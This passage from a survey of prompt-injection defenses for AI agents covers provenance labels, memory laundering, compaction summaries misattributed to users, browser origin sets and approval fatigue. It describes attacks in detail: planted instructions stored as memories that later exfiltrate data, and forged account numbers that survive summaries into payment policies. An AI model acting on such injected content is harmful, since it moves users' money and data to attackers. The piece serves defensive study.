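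All three must refer to exactly the same action. The system refuses if a field is unlabeled or a source is unknown. Trusted code can make narrow exceptions. For instance, it can check that a path from the log lies within the project, then release it for use only in the path field.

Santos-Grueiro also tracks what influenced a choice, as well as where the characters came from. If the agent chose the file-writing tool because of something in the log, the choice counts as coming from the log, even if a trusted list supplied the tool's name. This is the right rule for prompt injection, because the attacker often needs only to affect a choice. It is also demanding, because the software has to assume, as FIDES does, that anything the model read may have influenced the choice.

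Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through in 400 coding episodes, and the agent safely completed the task in 231 of them. The other 169 don't measure how much the rule alone reduced task completion, because malformed output and poor solutions also counted as failures.

### Losing the source in memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. In Louck's example, an agent doing research reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction as a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own harmless note and sends the list. If the software labels the note only with its most recent author, the agent, the record no longer shows that the instruction came from a web page.

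*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem. When a model condenses its experience into short memories, the explicitly malicious wording and the source can disappear while the trigger for the action remains. The paper proposes tying the source of each memory to the particular arguments of a later tool call.

Louck identifies two further ways to lose track of where content came from. A trusted tool may repeat hostile text, or an attacker may plant several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm each other. The proposed defense sets a memory's authority when it arrives, based on the channel it came through. Untrusted text alone can never authorize a consequential action, and neither can anything derived from it, even if the new wording looks harmless. The agent may act on such a memory only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the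 user authorizes that exact action.

Louck tested this design and four alternatives on eight models. The table gives the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defense | Hostile text stored as it was | Source lost through summary, tool or copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring each memory for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each memory derived from | 0% | 47% |
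| Labels that cover one session, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| Authority fixed on arrival | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row tests Louck's own version of the CaMeL and FIDES approach, not the two systems themselves. That version assumes stored memories are clean, so it failed when they were not. The zeros in the last row assume that the software identifies each channel correctly, and a hijacked account breaks that assumption.

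Setting content's authority when it arrived did not block any legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Actions that relied on a single outside source always needed the user's confirmation. In a related test, removing the rule that lets trusted sources confirm a value reduced the agent's utility from 96% to 77%, so the strict default is tolerable mainly because of that rule.

An agent's memory can also list permissions the agent doesn't have, even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) traces this to memory updates that record a passing mention of a permission as a new grant, or that fail to store a real change. If a user withdraws an agent's access to a folder and the memory isn't updated, the agent will keep using the folder because it believes it still has permission.

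### Summaries that take the user's place

Memory can also fail within a single long task. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the surrounding software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Programmers call this compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, and the software inserted the summary as a message from the user every time.

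This is dangerous for a defense like Progent, which derives its permissions from the user's request. In one example, a user asks a banking agent what she spent in March, and a transaction in the account contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because her question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as an unfinished task. Progent treats that task as her request and writes a policy that permits a transfer to the attacker and no other transfers.

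Progent normally writes its first policy once per session, and that policy would be safe from this attack. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with a new one. The system they attacked was therefore modified, but it is much closer to what long conversations require.

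A policy can permit payment to an attacker even after the user has named the right account. In another test, a user gives the agent her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by the attacker, states a different number as fact. After compaction, she asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on her own words never permitted payment to the attacker's account, but policies based on the summary did in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

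The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting injected instructions. Two of them flagged 219 of the 220 that they kept in their summaries. They rarely flagged a false account number, which looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues proved that this problem has no solution in the text alone. For any system that sees only text and has no separate record of its authors,

```
P(accept genuine record) − P(accept forged record) ≤ D
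```

Here D is the total variation distance between genuine and forged records, which is the largest difference between their probabilities of falling in any one set of texts. If D is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine rent notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the style of genuine notices perfectly, D is zero and the system accepts both equally often. A more capable model can get closer to this limit but can't pass it.

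To avoid relying on text alone, the policy software attaches a code, computed with a secret key, to each message when it arrives from the user. During compaction, the software keeps the user's messages word for word, then checks that they are genuine, complete and in order. The policy model reads only these messages, while the agent still works from the summary. If a check fails, the policy permits nothing.

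Fei and colleagues replayed 40 attacked tasks. When the policy came from the summary, seven attacks succeeded and the agent completed nine of the user's tasks. With the new check, and with the summary presented as a tool result, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. A simpler fix, which moved the summary and derived the policy from the user's latest message alone, also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 18 tasks. But that policy leaves out what the user said earlier, and in the rent test it allowed any recipient.

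OpenAI has used a related fix in Codex since 15 October 2026, when its reviewing model began attributing summaries to the assistant. In a test with a falsified summary, the reviewer approved 5 of 33 attacker calls before the change and none after.

Both fixes restore authorship information only for what the user wrote. If she asks the agent to pay whatever account is listed in the notice, her own request lets the notice determine the account, and Fei and colleagues' limit applies again until the software can authenticate the notice's sender.

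### Reusing web origins in browser agents

Agents that work in a browser seem to have an advantage, because the browser has already established every page's origin. The browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading data on another, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading one site and typing into another, just as its user could.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on simulated pages. The agent first handled private information on one site. The user then sent the agent to another site, where the attacker had planted a request for that information. When the second page was a Google Form, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser copied the information into the form in 29 of 30 runs.

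Their defense, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes the data to a different origin. It eliminated the violations in their tests. Software assigns the first label, but when the agent writes a summary or calculates an average, a model has to infer which pages contributed to the result. The stronger models did this accurately, with an average overlap of at least 0.955 between the inferred and true sets of origins, where 1 is a perfect match. But these results come from ordinary requests, and an attacker could try to mislead the model about its sources. SOPGuard could avoid the inference by assuming that every page in the history contributed, but the user would then get many needless warnings.

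*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a design that restricts which sites Google Chrome's agent can use for a task. The agent may only read origins in one set, but it may also click and type on origins in the other. If the user asks the agent to fill a shopping cart with ingredients from a recipe, the recipe site could be in the first set and the grocer's site in the second. The user's mail would be in neither, so an instruction hidden in the recipe couldn't make the agent open it.

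The browser enforces these limits, but models make several of the decisions that the limits depend on.

| Decision | How Chrome makes it |
|---|---|
| Which new sites are relevant to the task | A model that sees no untrusted page content |
| Whether the agent may click or type on a site | A fixed rule, based on the sets |
| Whether the agent sees an embedded frame from an unrelated site | A fixed rule, based on the sets |
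| Whether to open an address that the model wrote | A fixed check that the address is public and known, plus the relevance check for a new site |
| Whether an action serves the user's goal | A second model, which sees only a description of the action |
| Whether to ask before opening a banking or medical site | A fixed list of sensitive sites |
| Whether to ask before a purchase or message | Partly the agent, which "will try to pause" |

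The model that picks the sites receives no page text, so it is much harder to attack than the planning model, though it can still misjudge what a task needs. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the set of sites where the agent could both read and act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again described a limit to relevant origins but didn't mention a separate read-only set. Without one, the agent would have permission to type on the recipe site too.

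Origin sets restrict the damage an attack can do, because most of the user's accounts are out of reach during any one task. They protect much less against an attack from inside a permitted site. The grocer's customer reviews have the grocer's origin, and so does anything an advertiser's script writes into the page. Iqbal notes that such content therefore gets past Chrome's rule for hiding frames.

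SPIDES is more precise because it uses the site's own labels for each part of a page. Zverev and colleagues tested it on 28 simulated websites under the harsh assumption that an attacker chose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attacks succeeded against SPIDES, compared with 53% to 73% against SOPGuard, which doesn't check for harm within a single site. With SPIDES, the agent completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers labeled every element correctly and assumed that the user never approves the wrong thing. Real sites would have to add the labels themselves, and Iqbal doubts that they will, given how slowly websites have adopted other security measures.

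INTACT needs no cooperation from websites. It shows the model one element of a page at a time and lets the resulting action affect only that element. The model therefore never sees an advertisement's instruction to click the "buy" button together with the button itself. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past the planning step, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent, and those could only produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. INTACT's recording code runs inside the web page, however, so it relies on the page's scripts not tampering with it. Iqbal notes that moving the code into the browser would remove this reliance.

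## Tasks in which untrusted content must affect the action

Even if every label were correct, a rule that stops untrusted text from affecting actions would forbid work that people want from an agent, such as acting on a meeting request, a bill or a bug report. The browser's rule for passkeys rarely blocks anything users want to do, so the third premise is harder to meet for agents. Letting someone override the rule allows this work, but it also gives attackers a weaker path to target, as a fallback login does, which is a problem for the fourth premise.

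### How many tasks depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, sort tasks by whether one fixed set of steps would work whatever the data turned out to be. Let d be everything the agent's tools could read, such as the mailbox and files, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences, each ending in a reply to the user, that complete the task for that d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every case:

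```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅    (over every possible d)
```

Otherwise it is data-dependent, meaning that the correct actions vary with what the agent finds. Three office requests show the difference.

- **Forwarding.** The user wants her three latest emails sent to a colleague on Slack. The agent fetches them and sends them on as a variable, without reading them.
- **Summarising.** She wants a summary sent instead. The steps are still fixed, but a quarantined model has to read the emails, and a hostile one could make it return an empty summary.
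- **Scheduling.** She wants a calendar event if any of the emails asks for a meeting. One mailbox calls for an event and another doesn't, so no single sequence works for both.

Costa and colleagues classified all 97 AgentDojo tasks this way.

| Setting | Fixed steps, no reading | Fixed steps, quarantined model reads | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
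| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

That is about 26, 51 and 20 tasks. Roughly four fifths of the tasks could therefore run on fixed steps, but in banking, where mistakes cost money, more than two fifths could not.

The four-fifths figure is also generous because it depends on a lenient policy. In the FIDES tests, the rule for payments checked only whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to pay, and did not check the labels on the amount and the account number. A stricter rule would block some ordinary requests. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't supply her account number, so the agent has to find it in a tool result. The user has still authorised the payment.

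Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, divide tasks differently, by whether someone could write the whole program, including its branches, before the agent reads anything. The scheduling request passes this test because the program can include the branch "if there is a request, create an event". A request to find the boss's email and follow its instructions fails because the task itself is in the email.

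They cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of errands on websites, which found that ordinary code could handle 81% of the tasks, that the other 19% needed a model to interpret text within a fixed program, and that no task needed a new plan based on untrusted content. Their own agent, Baya, writes its program before visiting the site and completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An agent that chose each step as it went completed 66.7%, even though it could also use the sites' programming interfaces. Planning ahead therefore need not make an agent less useful for errands like these.

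However, the researchers had to build Baya's interface to each website by hand. The zero may also reflect how benchmarks are designed more than what users ask for. Benchmark tasks need an outcome that a program can score, which is a good reason to leave out requests like "deal with my inbox".

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked were open-ended in this way. The user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which might be to schedule a payment or change her address. A better model wouldn't help, because she has let the file's author choose the action. Obeying her request and obeying an injection in the file would lead to the same action, so FIDES blocks both.

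### One bit from the mailbox

The scheduling request is easier because the user has named the only action she wants. Costa and colleagues describe how FIDES could carry it out:

1. The planner fetches the three emails, and FIDES stores their text in variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only "true" or "false" as the answer.
3. The planner opens that answer and learns one bit.
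4. If the answer is "true", the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which stays closed.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool and passes it the variable.

Strictly, the last call breaks the rule, because the planner has read an untrusted "true". Costa and colleagues handle this by adding a value's type to its label. A policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false answer where it would reject untrusted text. In effect, the operator endorses all such answers in advance. The AgentDojo tests did not enforce these types, so the FIDES scores are not evidence of how well this method works.

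An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can choose any answer the type allows. With k questions that each have n options, he can choose among n^k sequences of answers, which is k × log₂(n) bits of information.

| What the planner reads | Possible results | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One choice from ten | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
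| Three choices from ten | 1,000 | 10 |
| Ten letters, one at a time | About 141 trillion | 47 |

The answers in the last row are enough to spell any ten-letter word. A planner that asks for a name one letter at a time is reading free text again, so an operator has to limit the number of questions as well as the type of answer. A program written in advance can set a tighter limit. If it has four possible endings, ten answers can only select one of those four.

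*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on this idea. Only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list may pass from the quarantined model to the planner, and lists must be short so that nobody can encode a message in them. For each review, the shopping agent receives two whole numbers from 0 to 10 instead of the text. One rates how strongly the review supports the product, and the other rates how relevant it is. This allows 121 possible results per review, none of which can carry an instruction to open another site. The bug-fixing agent receives a file name, a line number and a type of bug instead of the bug report.

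This stops injected instructions but not lies, which Jacob and colleagues leave out of scope. A seller who posts fifty glowing reviews of his own product will get high scores without injecting any instructions. Chow and colleagues also exclude such attacks, which they call outcome manipulation. In their example, a seller's text leads the agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user wanted.

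Untrusted content can cause serious harm even when it can select from only a few outcomes. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a supplier's $50,000 invoice once the supplier confirms that the goods have shipped. The planner reads one bit, whether the supplier has confirmed shipment, and a dishonest supplier can set it by writing a false email. Similarly, in a worked example for FIDES, the user wants a hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4, and a single "true" from the quarantined model leads to a booking. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that one bit can be enough to steer a planner into the branch an attacker wants.

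If the company has fixed the payee and the amount, at worst it pays its own supplier $50,000 for goods that haven't shipped. That may be a serious loss, but the company can calculate it beforehand. If the payee and amount come from the email in a closed variable, like the meeting details, the attacker can choose them. The one-bit limit then controls whether the agent pays, but not whom or how much. The payment rule in the FIDES tests would have blocked this payment because the planner had read an untrusted answer. If an operator added an exception for true-or-false answers, the rule would allow the payment, because it doesn't check the labels on the payee and the amount.

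### Checking a value against a trusted source

An agent can sometimes use an untrusted value safely because something trusted can confirm it. Seip and colleagues built this check into SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In their example, a user wants a Python package that prints colored text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A stranger wrote the post, so the agent can't install whatever it names without checking.

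In SA-CUA, a component that has never seen the candidate name works out what to expect, using only trusted sources such as the user's request, her contact list and what the planning model already knew. Ordinary software then compares the candidate with that expectation. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but he can't get a value of his choosing through it. Asking a second model whether the name looks right would be a mistake, because a long enough "name" could contain text that persuades the model to accept it.

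As with a passkey registration, the right answer comes from somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaced a value with a false one of the same type, such as a colleague's email address with a lookalike. With one planning model, the attack worked on an unprotected agent at least once in three runs in 43.6% of tasks. With another, it worked in 38.5% of tasks in a single run. The attack never worked on SA-CUA. SA-CUA completed about as many of the tasks as the unprotected agent (50.9% against 53.4% with the first model, and 69.2% against 60.3% with the second).

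On a set of 99 ordinary tasks with no attacker, SA-CUA completed about half, while the unprotected agent completed about nine in ten. Some of these tasks required the agent to act on information that no trusted source could confirm. For example, if someone wants a used laptop in good condition, often only the seller has described its condition. Seip and colleagues also compromise on which sources to trust. They accept GitHub as an authority on which project is genuine, although anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

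A request to "follow the instructions on screen" gives SA-CUA nothing to check against. A classifier looks for such requests before the agent starts and prompts the user to be more specific when it finds one.

### Approval prompts as a fallback

When software can't confirm a value, most designs ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for structural defenses. They add that asking the user brings back human judgement, which an attacker can target.

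An approval prompt is a fallback, much like the texted code that a bank still accepts alongside a passkey. An attacker doesn't have to defeat the policy check if he can get the user to override it. A careful bank can abolish texted codes, since customers need them only when they have lost their passkeys. Approvals are harder to abolish because an agent's user may need one for every data-dependent task, and an operator who removes them also gives up that work.

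Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurement so far is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

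Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people in that position were less careful in the 2007 bank study. But 13.6% would need a very large correction to be reassuring. The reviewer is also a model, so the defense still relies on judgement. It avoids the problem of human fatigue but lets through about one dangerous command in nine.

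Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence that they approve without reading, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Some of those rejections must be about the quality of the work rather than its safety, but users evidently do read a plan when asked to approve the whole job.

Many approval prompts would be hard to judge even for someone who read them all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains. Microsoft acknowledges a similar weakness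 in Agent Framework, describing its approval prompts as coarse.

Approvals given out of fatigue can also become permanent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may have been tired. Yet a "don't ask again" button treats an approval as a lasting preference. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked it for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, where the quality of the prompts hardly matters.

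### Rules that users write themselves

Users could avoid most approval prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. That is a lot of work if somebody has to write a policy for each task, as Dongol notes of policies on what an agent may release. A few broad rules would be easier. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading their private messages.

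| How people controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 60% |
| A model screened actions and asked about ten of them | 54% |
| Wrote four rules beforehand | 40% |

The people in the last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the 148 that went ahead, a person had approved 133. This group still felt about as much in control as the others.

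The study had no attacker, and Yan assigned some of the last participants to the rule-writing group rather than randomizing them. The difference between that group and the one with a screening model was also too uncertain to rely on. Still, the results give little sign that the public is ready to write security policies.

A rule also needs software that can tell which tools it covers. Yan separately tested a model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. When a user's rule was "never", the model let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, even though none of the descriptions were written to mislead. Progent's results on AgentDyn showed similar problems with policies written by models.

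### When the harm is in the text

A policy check runs before a tool call, so it can't prevent harm from an answer that leads to no call. One AgentDojo attack makes a travel agent recommend a particular place to the user in glowing terms. The count of successful attacks on FIDES excludes such cases, but if the user believes the recommendation and books a room herself, perhaps after logging in with a passkey, the attacker has got what he wanted.

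A summary can also mislead by omission. If a supplier's email announces a product recall, and hostile text in another email makes the quarantined model drop that item, the user may never learn of the recall. The agent has broken no rule, and she will see no request to approve the omission.

FIDES keeps the "untrusted" label on such text, and an application could display it. The studies of padlocks and security pictures give little reason to think readers would take much notice of the label, and nearly every summary of mail or web pages would carry the same warning. Showing the original passage beside any claim that matters would probably help more, although the reader must still decide whether to believe it.

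Microsoft tells developers they can do without FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools and its worst failure is a wrong answer. That is sensible advice for an agent that writes news digests, but poor advice for one that checks whether two medicines are safe together, because a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### Making a wrong judgement cheaper

An operator who can't remove a judgement can still limit the harm from a wrong one. The operator could restrict the scheduling agent to creating events on the user's own calendar, without inviting anyone. A false request would then block an hour of her calendar, which she could clear with one click. The policy in the FIDES tests permits events without participants even after the agent has read untrusted text, because such events disclose nothing. If she wants to invite guests, the agent can leave the invitations as drafts.

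The same approach works for other actions. An agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, or hold a payment for a day. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone, so that people know which ones deserve their attention. The approach doesn't help with secrets, since nobody can take back a password once a stranger has read it.

Fewer, more detailed approval prompts would also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of the 15 commercial systems it compares ask for approval of every command or call. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan at the start and the finished change at the end. Given how often people reject Claude's plans, Devin's approach looks like a better use of their attention. For a payment, the prompt should show the exact payee and amount, as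 Secure Payment Confirmation does, and also where the account number came from. A user who knows the right number can then catch a false one, but the prompt helps much less if the user asked the agent to find the number.

The model's own resistance to injection is a useful second layer behind these defenses. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automated reviewer on, and 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated reviewer, 5.83% succeeded. The attack texts had been tuned against an older Claude model, so these rates don't show what an attacker could achieve by tuning them against the newer ones.

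A model that resists injected instructions may still act on false facts. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest cases on two Claude models with the standard safeguards on. Opus 5 resisted all ten. Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to someone who had written from an address resembling a colleague's. The same kind of deception worked on the customers who mistook two v's for a "w".

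### Which tasks still need someone to judge

The table sorts tasks by what the untrusted content controls. The sorting depends on the labels being correct and on the rules covering the sensitive values as well as the choice of tool.

| What untrusted text controls | Example | What security depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the content passed along | Forward three emails to a named colleague | Software, as far as the action and recipient go |
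| A value that a trusted source can confirm | Send Bob a file, with Bob in the contact list | Software and the trusted source |
| A choice among actions fixed beforehand | Add an event without guests if an email asks for one | A model may choose wrongly, but the worst option on the list limits the damage |
| A sensitive value that nothing can confirm | Pay a new supplier at the account on its invoice | The user's or the model's judgement |
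| The task itself | Follow the instructions in a file | The user's or the model's judgement |
| What the user believes | Summarise hotel reviews | The model's and the reader's judgement |

A user can often move a task up this table by giving a more specific instruction. "Pay the bill in this file" lets whoever wrote the file choose the payee and the amount. "Pay my electricity company what this bill says, up to $200" lets them choose only the amount, up to that limit, provided the company's account is already on record. The user has to know who her electricity company is and roughly what she owes, which most people do. She couldn't be as specific about a hundred unread emails, because she wants the agent to find out what is in them.
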